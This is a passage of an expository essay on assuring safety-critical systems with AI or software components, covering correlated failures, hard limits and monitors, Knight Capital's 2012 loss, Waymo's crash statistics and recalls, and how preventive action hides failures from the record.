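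In the 1980s, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently, and reported the results in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. After every program had passed 200 random tests to enter the experiment, all 27 were run on a million more. Six never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of tests. Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with the roughly 126 expected if their failures had been independent.

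One program failed on 323 tests. A program from the other university failed on 936, including all 323 of those. If their failures had been independent, both would have failed on the same test about once in 3.3 million tests. They actually did so about once in 3,100, so the pair was no better than the first program alone. The programmers had worked separately but sometimes made the same mistakes. For example, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one overlooked one of the possible arrangements.

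The programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment were short and mostly written by people with little professional experience, and Knight and Leveson do not conclude that multiple versions are useless. Littlewood and Rushby note that the average benefit in the experiment was considerable, and that Airbus flight controls have apparently had no critical failure where engineers used diverse software. But the benefit is hard to quantify for a particular system.

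Testing rarely shows how often versions of very reliable software fail together. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, imagine versions that each fail once in 10,000 hours, with joint failures once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would most likely include no joint failure. An analyst who assumed that three such versions failed independently would predict a joint failure about once in 33 million hours, over 300 times too optimistic.

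According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), language models have made code so cheap to write that people are again experimenting with many versions of a program written to one specification. The lower cost does not make those versions fail independently, and neural networks trained on the same data do not necessarily fail independently either.

### Limits on grids, markets and roads

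A protective relay on a power line measures current and voltage, and opens a circuit breaker when they leave a preset range. It works without any information about the software that caused the problem. Operating limits can take effect earlier. The 400,000 building controllers described above could add 2,000 megawatts of demand at once if they shared a fault. If separate hardware lets each building raise its demand by at most 1 kilowatt every five minutes, the same fault adds 400 megawatts in the first five minutes and takes 25 minutes to reach the full 2,000, which gives grid operators time to respond.

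Brokers can limit the price and size of each order, as well as the total position that a trading program builds up. Since 2011, US rules have required brokers with direct market access to have controls that block erroneous orders and orders that exceed preset credit or capital thresholds, according to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). The limit on the total position is essential because a faulty program can send millions of orders that each look normal.

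A checker in a self-driving car calculates the distance the car needs to stop and rejects any plan that leaves less clear road than that. At 20 metres per second, with half a second to react and braking at 6 metres per second squared, the distance is 10 + 20²/(2 × 6), or about 43 metres. If no acceptable plan arrives, the checker brings the car to a safe stop. Engineers can verify the checker's arithmetic far more easily than the network that made the plan.

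### The missing limits at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, a software error cost the American broker Knight Capital over $460 million in 45 minutes of trading. Programmers had written the software themselves, so this was not an AI failure, but it shows how much harm a faulty component can do when no automatic limit contains it.

The SEC order traces the error to Knight's order router, which divided each customer order into smaller ones and sent them to trading venues. The router still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop sending orders once the customer's order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved that counter elsewhere in the program without retesting Power Peg. After the move, Power Peg would no longer have stopped when it should, but the fault stayed hidden because nobody was using the function.

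In July 2012 Knight prepared its router for a new New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight installed the code in stages from 27 July, but a technician failed to copy it to one of the eight servers. No written procedure required a second technician to check the work, and nobody noticed the omission.

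When the programme began on 1 August, seven servers worked correctly, but on the eighth the flag activated Power Peg. In response to 212 customer orders, that server sent millions of smaller ones, which produced over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customer orders were complete, but the router never received this information. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted purchases in 80 stocks and $3.15 billion of unwanted sales in 74 others. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of all trading.

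Knight had some controls. One kept an order's price within 9.5% of the best price in the market, but it did not apply to these orders because they had arrived before the market opened. No control compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. The unexplained trades accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, but exceeding the limit did not stop the router. Knight's main risk screen gave no alerts and did not show the limits, so staff had to remember them. It also lagged when trading was heavy.

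From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them before trading began at 9:30.

The unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average. At that pace, an automatic $2 million limit would have stopped the router within a second, even if nobody knew that Power Peg existed. The final loss was about 7% of the positions. At that rate, the loss on $2 million would have been roughly $140,000, although orders already on their way would have added to it.

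The market access rule also requires a broker's chief executive to certify each year that the broker's controls comply with the rule. Knight's 2012 certificate did not include this statement. According to NYU Law's *Knight Capital Americas LLC*, a record of the case, the company agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges. It neither admitted nor denied the regulator's findings.

### When stopping is not safe

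Littlewood and Rushby's bound assumes that the system can always reach a safe state. A reactor can usually shut down, but an aircraft in flight has to keep flying. In systems like aircraft, a monitor can only turn a malfunction into a loss of function, and a fallback has to take over. If the fallback fails in 1% of the cases where channel A fails, it adds 10⁻³ × 10⁻² to the risk. The bound in the earlier example then doubles from 10⁻⁵ to 2 × 10⁻⁵, before any allowance for common causes.

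Grids have only a partial safe state. Disconnecting a generator protects it, but in the Iberian blackout each disconnection raised the voltage, which caused more generators to disconnect. Halting a trading program leaves its positions in place, as happened at Knight. A driverless car can usually stop safely, but not on a railway crossing. An auditor therefore has to examine the fallback in the conditions where it would be used, including when many units use it at once.

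### When the monitor has to see what the component sees

The stopping-distance calculation is simple only if the checker knows where the obstacles are. If the checker gets their positions from the same camera network as the driving software, both will fail when the network misses a pedestrian. If this common-cause failure happens on one relevant demand in 10,000, the total probability of failure per demand is at least 10⁻⁴, even if the checker's arithmetic is proved correct.

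Engineers can give the checker a different sensor and a simpler task. Radar or laser measurements may show that something solid is ahead without identifying it. But heavy rain can affect several sensors together, and a checker that brakes for anything solid may brake for a harmless object beside the road. If the checker needs another neural network to tell harmless objects from real hazards, it can no longer plausibly be perfect. The auditor would then have two ordinary channels and could not simply multiply their failure rates.

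A monitor can also measure the wrong thing. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. According to Littlewood and Rushby, a separate device monitored the fuel level, but the warning computer used its signal only if both fuel-control computers had failed. This rule was probably meant to prevent false alarms. One of those computers could no longer send commands to the pumps, but the system still rated it the healthier of the two. Littlewood and Rushby recommend monitoring a property taken directly from the aircraft's safety argument, such as how the fuel is distributed between tanks. An alarm based on fuel distribution could have sounded much earlier.

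### When needless interventions cause harm

In 1997, an American Airlines Airbus A300 stalled and rolled at more than 40 degrees a second. Its monitoring system treated roll rates that high as implausible, so it registered a failed data connection and triggered a reset. The reset blanked the pilots' instrument displays while they were trying to recover. The monitor had met its specification, so proving that it did would not have prevented the reset.

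A monitor that would miss a failure causes harm only when the main component fails, but one that intervenes needlessly can cause harm by itself. Littlewood and Rushby therefore suggest that a 1 in 1,000 chance that the monitor is imperfect may be acceptable for missed failures, but that harmful needless interventions may require a chance of one in a million. If tests show that such interventions are rare, a higher chance can be acceptable for them.

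This requirement is hard to meet when checks are frequent. Suppose a driving checker makes ten decisions a second and brakes needlessly on one in 10 million. Each car then brakes needlessly about once every 278 hours. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving ten hours a day, would do so about 36 times a day, and some of those stops could cause rear-end crashes. Loosening the checker's limits would reduce needless braking but let through more plans that are dangerous. To set the balance, an operator has to judge which interventions were needed, and that is often hard to do afterward.

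### A person as the monitor

When nobody can build an adequate automatic monitor, developers often assign the job to a person. Adelard describes three arrangements: the system acts only on request, a person approves its key decisions, or a person supervises and steps in when necessary. Adelard considers approval the most realistic for nuclear uses, but warns that it may not suit rapid decisions or large volumes of data. In the control room that screens 16,992 outages a day, one person checking every answer around the clock would have about five seconds for each.

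Supervising a system without approving its actions takes less work but leaves less time to react. The supervisor has to notice that something may be wrong, check whether it is, and stop the harm before anyone repairs the cause. At Knight, senior staff saw large positions building up when the market opened, but could not quickly determine where they came from. Meanwhile, the positions grew by an average of about $148 million a minute. Supervisors in that situation need the authority and the means to stop the system before they find the cause.

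A supervisor may also miss an error because, as Adelard points out, a wrong but highly plausible output is difficult to tell from a correct one. People may miss the same cases as the component, such as a pedestrian in a dark image, so an auditor should treat the supervisor as an ordinary second channel and not multiply the two error rates as if they were independent. Suppose a supervisor catches 95% of easy errors and 50% of hard ones. If 80% of the component's errors are hard, the supervisor catches only 59% of all its errors.

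An auditor can measure how well reviewers catch a component's errors by planting wrong answers among its normal outputs, in a simulator or with a safeguard that keeps them from taking effect. The planted errors should be as rare as real ones, because a reviewer who expects an error every few minutes will be more alert than one who has not seen any for a month.

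## Comparing driverless cars with human drivers

On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child who had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV near her school in Santa Monica, California. She had minor injuries. According to Waymo's account, reported in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026), the car braked from about 17 miles an hour to under 6 before it hit her. Waymo used a model to estimate that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 miles an hour.

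Waymo's claim is about what would have happened with a human driver. Nobody can rerun the collision to check, so the claim depends entirely on the model. It is easier to estimate how many crashes human drivers would have had in place of a whole fleet, because millions of people drive in the same cities. An auditor can multiply their crash rate per mile by the fleet's mileage and compare the result with the fleet's actual number of crashes.

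### How Waymo builds its benchmark

To estimate the human crash rate, Waymo starts with police-reported crashes and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates. It keeps only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its cars use, and leaves out freeways. It then counts vehicles in crashes, not crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. The per-driver rate is the right one to compare with a single company's cars. In 2022, American drivers had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles when counted by crash and 3.3 when counted by vehicle, so using the lower rate would make a driverless fleet look over 70% worse by comparison.

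Waymo then adjusts for location. Dense parts of a city have more crashes per mile, and a taxi fleet spends more of its time there. If *mᵢ* is the distance Waymo's cars drove in area *i*, and *hᵢ* is the human crash rate there, the number of crashes to expect from human drivers is

*E* = Σ *mᵢhᵢ*, summed over all areas.

The last adjustment is for crashes that nobody reports to the police. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Dividing the police figure by 0.68 corrects for this and raises the figure by 47%. Waymo makes this correction for injury crashes, but not for crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments.

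Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports it must file with NHTSA, which cover every alleged injury, and includes them regardless of fault. It uses police reports to decide which injuries were serious. It leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car, because such a car would not appear in police data either. For example, if a Waymo car stops abruptly and two other cars collide while avoiding it, the comparison excludes that crash.

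### The record to June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer injury crashes (841 fewer) than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death (55 fewer).

There were 55 fewer serious crashes than expected, a reduction of 94.8% before rounding, so the expected number was 58 (55/0.948) and the observed number was three. The same calculation for injury crashes gives about 1,024 expected and 183 observed. Multiplying Waymo's mileage in each city by its published rates shows which cities the serious crashes come from.

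| City | Million miles | Serious crashes expected from human drivers | Serious crashes observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 9 | 1 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 32 | 2 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 10 | 0 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 4 | 0 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 2 | 0 |

(The expected numbers add up to 57 because the published rates are rounded.)

With only three serious crashes, chance could have affected the count substantially. If serious crashes follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying average runs from 0.62 to 8.77. An average of 0.62 would produce three or more crashes only 2.5% of the time, and an average of 8.77 would produce three or fewer equally rarely. The interval is 1% to 15% of the human figure of 58, a reduction of 85% to 99%. For injury crashes, the interval runs from about 157 to 212, a reduction of 79%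 to 85%. Both intervals assume the human benchmark is exact.

San Francisco accounts for over half of the expected serious crashes, so the result depends heavily on the benchmark for that city. Without San Francisco, there was one serious crash against 25 expected, which still means a reduction of at least 78%. Atlanta's reduction of 100% is much weaker evidence, because human drivers would have had about a 15% chance of no serious crash over the same distance.

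### The insurance institute's study

In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, published a comparison that used a different method. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, examined NHTSA's reports on driverless and test vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024. They reduced 1,692 records to 977 separate incidents and discarded about a quarter of those, mostly because they were not really crashes, did not happen on public roads, or happened while a person was driving.

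They read the description of each remaining incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, rather than estimating how many human crashes go unreported. They answered yes or maybe for 159 of the 736 incidents. Of these, 64 involved Waymo's driverless cars, which had covered about 50 million miles. Their rate of 1.28 crashes per million miles was 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. Injury crashes were 81% less frequent.

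Waymo's rate for crashes of all severities was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 3% higher in Austin. The Austin figure comes from two crashes in 555,000 miles, compared with the 1.9 that human drivers would have had over the same distance. By the same Poisson method, Waymo's true rate there could have been from about an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times the human rate.

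Teoh and colleagues criticize the federal data. Companies must report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo publishes enough mileage to calculate a crash rate. The sample includes 41 crashes of driverless cars run by Cruise, a competitor that stopped driverless operation in 2023, but nobody outside the company can tell whether that was a high number for the distance driven. Companies also file duplicate reports and redact descriptions, sometimes completely. Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require companies to report monthly mileage for each location, because reading every crash description by hand will be impractical as fleets grow. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president accepts that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", but says that the current data cannot support continuous monitoring of a large expansion.

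NHTSA has since raised the damage threshold for reports, which removes many trivial scrapes. But Waymo (2025) explains that the new rules require more reports for some types of minor crash than for others, and that no human benchmark has the same imbalance. Waymo has therefore dropped the overall comparison, which included crashes of every severity. The change should not affect the injury comparisons.

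### Deaths alone

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths, because it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result. In the IIHS study, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes in 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, they would have been in roughly 1.1 fatal crashes over Waymo's 50 million miles. The Waymo cars were in none, but human drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of the same result.

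Over 271.3 million miles, human drivers would be expected to have about six fatal crashes. Waymo's three serious crashes include any fatal ones, so at most three were fatal, unless Waymo is still waiting for a police report on another. If none were fatal, the 3/*n* rule would put Waymo's fatal crash rate at no more than half the human rate. If all three were, the evidence that Waymo is safer would be weak, since drivers with the human rate would have three or fewer fatal crashes 15% of the time. Waymo's mileage is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but that distance is enough only if nobody has died.

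### How well the comparison holds up

Waymo chose the benchmark and has an interest in the result, but it publishes the data behind its figures, and its researchers have described the method in peer-reviewed papers. The IIHS study is a useful check, though it also relies on Waymo's mileage. The table compares the two sets of injury crash rates for human drivers to show where Waymo's choices matter most. It leaves out Waymo's correction for unreported crashes, so both columns give police-reported injury crashes per million miles.

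| City | Waymo's benchmark, uncorrected | IIHS benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Los Angeles | 1.69 | 1.73 |
| Austin | 2.21 | 1.42 |
| San Francisco | 4.56 | 1.27 |

The two benchmarks nearly agree in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but in San Francisco Waymo's is over three times as high. Much of the difference is probably geographic, because Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo gives more weight to the streets where its cars drive most. Waymo's approach suits a taxi fleet in a dense city better but requires more modelling. Using the IIHS rates for all four cities lowers the estimated reduction in injury crashes through June 2026 from 82% to about 53%. This comparison is unfavourable to Waymo, because it counts every alleged injury in a Waymo crash but only the human crashes that reached the police. Waymo's cars have a lower injury-crash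 rate than human drivers on either benchmark, but the size of the advantage is less certain than the confidence intervals suggest.

Another objection is that the average human driver is a low standard. The average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone, and many drivers have older cars without modern safety equipment. Waymo replies that it wants to measure the effect of its cars on roads as they are now. It also cites a 25-million-mile study with the insurer Swiss Re. Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021, so newer cars explain little of the difference. Nobody can do the same calculation for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles they drive. Those drivers would need to have 82% fewer injury crashes than average to match Waymo's figure. Teoh and colleagues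 add that a lower crash rate than human drivers does not in itself make a fleet "safe".

Driverless cars also travel empty between passengers, which leaves fewer people to injure. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes involved an empty car. Of those 31 crashes, 19% caused a known or possible injury, compared with 45% of the others. If crashes with empty cars had caused injuries as often as the others, the 81% reduction in injury crashes would have been roughly 74%. Waymo points out that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with airbag deployments are also down 82%.

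The limits on weather and roads are harder to answer. The cities in the comparison have little snow, and the published rates exclude freeways. Waymo also cannot adjust for time of day, because the human mileage figures are annual averages. The results therefore apply only to the roads and conditions in the data and should not be extended to, for example, a winter in Minneapolis. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) also describes a defect in which a Waymo car on a faster road might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop. As an interim remedy, Waymo tightened its weather restrictions and updated its maps (NHTSA, 2026). Part of the fleet's good record may come from restrictions like these, and it is legitimate to count that part as long as the company keeps them in place.

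Finally, the 271.3 million miles combine many software versions, and evidence about one version does not automatically apply to the next. Waymo replies that researchers routinely pool data this way, and that splitting the miles would leave too few for each version. More than four-fifths of the miles date from 2025 or later, so the average mainly describes recent software, but it would be slow to reveal a bad update. Over the 18 months from January 2025, the fleet averaged about 12 million miles a month. At its long-run crash rate, that mileage would produce about one serious crash every seven months. If an update made serious crashes five times as frequent, there would still be about a 50% chance of none in the first month.

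### The school-bus fault

In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children with its stop signals on. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* reports that cameras on Austin school buses recorded Waymo cars illegally passing the buses 19 times between 19 August and 14 November 2025. The school district, Austin ISD, put the average at 1.5 a week in a letter to Waymo. In one case, a Waymo car drove past a stopped bus moments after a student crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road.

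NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation of how its cars could pass stopped school buses. The driving software had long included features to keep the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After the update, a car that had stopped for a school bus could wrongly calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on while the bus's lights were still flashing. Waymo traced the problem in October and installed a correction between 5 and 17 November. In December it formally recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles.

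This was a serious fault by the definition used here, because driving past a bus while children are crossing could kill a child. Waymo's crash statistics were excellent while the fault was present, and the fault did not affect them because no car hit anyone as a result. Even a fault that causes crashes can be hard to see in an average. If a fault seriously injured a child once every 100 million miles, it would have added about three serious crashes to the three observed over Waymo's whole record, and the reduction compared with human drivers would still have been about 90%.

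Human drivers illegally pass school buses too. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, the district had issued more than 7,000 violations to vehicles of all kinds, compared with 24 for Waymo by January 2026. A police official replied that about 98% of those who received one in the first semester did not receive a second. Comparing Waymo with those drivers is unfair, because it treats a fleet of many cars as one driver. Still, a ticket may change one person's behaviour, whereas a software fault stays in every car until the company corrects it. Waymo says that its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers. Checking that would require knowing how many stopped buses each group meets, which neither Waymo nor the district appears to have published.

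### Whether the correction worked

The district complained that five of the 19 violations came after Waymo had assured it, on 5 November, that updates were in place. Those five do not show that the correction failed, because Waymo did not finish installing it until 17 November. Later violations are stronger evidence of failure. The district told CBS News about a 20th citation by 1 December, according to *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). Four more violations followed, on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January. A document on the Oregon Legislature's website describes a four-hour test using two Waymo cars and seven school buses of different makes, which the district supplied. Another two or three violations occurred even after this test.

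By mid-January, the record was weak evidence of the "material improvement" that Waymo claimed. Its cars committed five violations in the eight weeks after the correction, fewer than before. But if schools were closed for three of those weeks, the old rate would have produced only seven or eight, and the chance of five or fewer would have been 24%. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company had also refused the district's request to stop driving while children were boarding and leaving buses.

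At least one later violation had a different immediate cause: a remote assistant's mistake, which correcting the software's priorities could not have prevented. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car stopped for a bus on 12 January and sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove on past the extended stop arms. Five human-driven vehicles passed the same bus.

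The recall may not explain all the earlier violations either. Waymo linked 12 citations to the faulty behaviour, the first on 25 September, but the first of the 19 violations counted by the Austin district was on 19 August, before the release that introduced the fault. So at least seven violations either had another cause or came from this fault without Waymo linking them to it. An auditor who checked only that the known fault was gone could have approved the correction while other causes remained.

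On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had been adequate. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), the agency said that most of the incidents happened after November 2025, when Waymo had finished installing the correction. That is not true of the Austin incidents counted up to January, so the agency must be including later incidents or other cities. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

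That record is much better evidence than the previous winter's. If schools were open for about 20 of the weeks since March, the original Austin rate would have produced about 30 citations. By the 3/*n* rule, the rate is now below 0.15 a week, or about one every seven weeks. This assumes that Waymo's cars still meet as many stopped buses and that cameras still record the violations. The illegal passes have probably become much rarer, but the November 2025 correction did not end them.

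### The freeway pause of May 2026

Waymo's crash comparison covers only surface streets, so it could not have revealed a fault that appears only on freeways. In April 2026, six Waymo cars drove past signs closing freeway ramps in Phoenix and entered planned construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) says that Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars recognised closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, and in June it decided to recall the software on 3,871 vehicles. It began installing a correction on 16 June and resumed freeway driving from 25 June.

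According to the recall report, the software had failed to recognise the construction zones or had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. The school-bus fault also involved two reasonable aims, waiting for the bus and not blocking it, and the software gave priority to the wrong one. Testing each aim separately might miss both faults, so an auditor should look for situations in which the aims conflict.

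Five of the April events happened on one day, and all seven of the May events on another. Failures that share a cause are not independent, so they violate an assumption of the Poisson calculation. If those construction zones had been full of workers, one day could have produced more serious crashes than the fleet's entire record on surface streets. Waymo withdrew the cars from freeways the day after the May events without waiting for a crash rate to rise, which shows the value of close monitoring.

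### What grids and financial systems lack

Waymo can use human drivers as a control group because they do the same job in the same cities under the same traffic laws, and they have enough injury crashes for a benchmark. Miles driven measure exposure for both groups. Police forces and a federal regulator also collect crash reports that the company does not control.

A national grid has no such control group. When Terna's control room uses a neural network, there is no second Italian grid without one to compare it with. A comparison with the years before the neural network was installed would also pick up the effects of new solar farms, batteries and weather. Even a neighbouring country can be a poor benchmark. Spain and Portugal, for example, allowed different maximum voltages before the 2025 blackout. Major blackouts are also too rare for a country to show within a few decades that they have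 become less frequent. For small, frequent outages, a utility could make a fairer comparison by installing a component on a random half of its local lines.

A bank can do something similar with fraud by sending payments at random to an old model or a new one and comparing the losses. This works because one payment rarely affects another. The same kind of comparison would not work for a financial crisis, because banks lend to one another and hold many of the same assets. If trading models at half of the banks caused a crash, the other half would lose money too. The two groups' losses might then be similar, and an auditor comparing them could conclude that the models had done no harm.

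## Failures that prevention removes from the record

Comparing two groups can show roughly how many failures a system prevented, but a single event has no second group. When an alarm sounds, somebody acts on it, and nothing happens, the record looks the same whether the action prevented a failure or there was never any danger.

### One alarm and four possibilities

| | The danger was real | There was no danger |
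|---|---|---|
| Somebody acted | Prevented failure (never observed): nothing happens | Needless action (never observed): nothing happens |
| Nobody acted | Failure | Nothing happens |

The outcome shows whether there was danger if nobody acts, but a successful action prevents the harm that would have revealed the danger, so nobody can tell the two cells in the top row apart.

Suppose grid operators acted on 100 warnings from an AI component last year and saw no overload after any of them, while three overloads came without a warning. The component could have detected anywhere from none of the dangers, if every warning was wrong, to 100 of 103 (97%), if every warning was right. The operators know how many dangers it missed, but they can't calculate its detection rate or its false alarm rate.

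A quiet outcome may even count slightly against the alarm. Let π be the probability that the danger was real, before anyone knows the outcome, and let *e* be the probability that the action prevents a failure when the danger is real. Then

P(danger was real | nothing happened) = π*e* / (π*e* + 1 − π).

If the action always works, *e* is 1 and the probability stays at π, so the operators learn nothing from the outcome. If π is 50% and the action works 90% of the time, the probability falls to 47%. The operators can learn more from many such events. If 100 warnings had all been right, about ten overloads should have occurred despite the same action. By the 3/*n* rule, seeing none means that at most about 30% of the warnings were right. The operators can draw this conclusion only if they know how often their action fails.

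### Loans that nobody made

The top row of the table covers a bank that refuses a loan. The bank sees repayment or default only if it makes the loan. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) uses the term "selective labels" for cases like this, in which one possible decision leaves the outcome unobserved.

Suppose a bank receives 10,000 applications and approves 8,000, and 240 of those borrowers default. The default rate among all applicants would be 2.4% if the 2,000 refused applicants would all have repaid, and 22.4% if they would all have defaulted. The bank's record is consistent with any rate in that range.

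Retraining a model only on the cases it accepted can make its mistakes permanent. If a credit model wrongly refuses seasonal workers, the bank has no record of them repaying, so the next model has no data that would correct the error. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies models that determine whose outcomes the decision-maker sees, and calls training only on accepted cases a naive solution.

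Statisticians often correct a biased sample by giving extra weight to the cases that resemble the missing ones. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, warn that such methods often fail when earlier decisions determine which outcomes are recorded, even if the data include everything that influenced those decisions. If a bank refuses everyone below a certain score, it has no borrowers with such scores to weight more heavily. They propose drawing on cases where experts consistently make the same decision, which helps only if the experts are right.

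The most direct remedy is to approve a random share of the applicants whom the model would refuse. Suppose the bank earns $1,000 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses $6,000 on a default, so it breaks even at a default rate of about 14%. It approves 100 of the 2,000 refused applicants at random, and 20 default. The bank loses $120,000 on the defaults and earns $80,000 on the other loans, so the test costs $40,000. The 95% confidence interval for the default rate runs from about 13% to 29%, so the bank still cannot be sure that refusing these applicants was right. With 400 loans and 80 defaults, the test costs $160,000, but the interval narrows to between 16% and 24%. This is entirely above the break-even rate, so the bank can conclude that refusing the group as a whole was right.

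This remedy needs only a fair lottery and staff who treat the test loans like any others. But the bank has to wait until the loans are repaid or default, and the results may be out of date if interest rates change in the meantime. Default also harms the borrowers. The bank could limit the damage by testing only applicants just below the threshold, but it would then learn nothing about those further below it.

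Another remedy is to compare decision-makers who differ in strictness. Suppose a bank assigns applications at random to two loan officers. Of every 1,000 applicants, the strict officer approves 700, of whom 14 default, and the lenient officer approves 900, of whom 36 default. The lenient officer's extra 200 loans led to 22 extra defaults, so applicants only the lenient officer would approve default at a rate of about 11%.

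The bank makes no loans only for this test, but it has to make more assumptions. The lenient officer must be willing to approve everyone the strict one would, or the 11% mixes different groups. The officers must also affect repayment only by approving or refusing, not by setting different interest rates, for example. Even then, the bank learns nothing about the 100 applicants in 1,000 whom both would refuse. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) analyses this approach as an instrumental-variable problem, which uses a source of variation unrelated to the applicants. It calls the assumptions needed to determine a model's error rate from such data overly strong. If one credit model scores every application, there are no strict and lenient officers to compare, so the bank would have to vary the threshold between branches.

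Real decisions are also more complicated than yes or no. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail. A judge sets an amount, and a defendant who cannot raise it may stay in jail. The defendant's money therefore partly determines whether anyone learns how they would have behaved on release. Similarly, an applicant may turn down a loan because of the rate, so the bank does not learn whether they would have repaid it.

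### Replaying an event without the intervention

An auditor can take the data from just before an intervention and simulate what would have happened without it. Letting a random share of overloads or collisions happen instead would be unsafe.

Suppose a screening network predicts that losing line A would overload line B. The operator reroutes power, and line A stays in service. To check the prediction, the auditor loads the saved grid state from before the rerouting, removes line A and runs the full power-flow calculation. If the calculated flow on line B exceeds its rating, the prediction was correct.

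That result does not show that rerouting prevented a blackout, because a blackout would also have required line A to fail and the overload to spread. To estimate the chance of both, the auditor needs a failure rate for the line and a model of how generators, protective relays and other operators would respond, and the estimate depends on what the model includes.

Salako and Muhammad describe a similar procedure for the monitor in a driverless car. Before looking at the log, the assessor fixes a rule for when an intervention is needed, such as when the planned movement would break a stated safety condition. If the monitor allowed the movement, what happened next usually shows whether that was right. If the monitor intervened, the assessor has to work out what would have happened otherwise, because a safe outcome after braking does not show that braking was necessary.

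An invented log in their paper shows how small the difference can be between a needed intervention and a false alarm. In one entry, the car is closing at 7.5 metres per second on an object 23.1 metres ahead, and the log marks the intervention as needed. In the next, the car is closing at 7.3 metres per second on an object 22.4 metres ahead, and the log marks the intervention as a false alarm. At those speeds the car would have reached the object in about 3.1 seconds in both cases, so the verdicts must depend on other information or on the reconstruction.

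Suppose the object in the first entry was a slower car. If neither car changes speed, they collide. But they don't collide if the driver ahead accelerates steadily at more than 7.5²/(2 × 23.1), or about 1.2 metres per second squared, which is gentle for a car. An assessor who assumes 1.0 concludes that the braking prevented a crash, while one who assumes 1.5 concludes that it was needless. Salako and Muhammad accept that such reconstructions depend on the model and may not be definitive, but they leave this uncertainty out of their own calculations. An auditor can at least rerun the reconstruction with a range of plausible reactions and report how often the conclusion changes.

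The auditor can also test the replay model on events in which nobody intervened, because their real outcomes are known. However, most of those events looked harmless, so a model that predicts them well may do worse on the dangerous ones. An operator can avoid part of the problem by first running a new component with its warnings recorded but not shown to anyone. People still act on dangers they notice themselves, so some outcomes remain hidden.

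### The year-2000 problem

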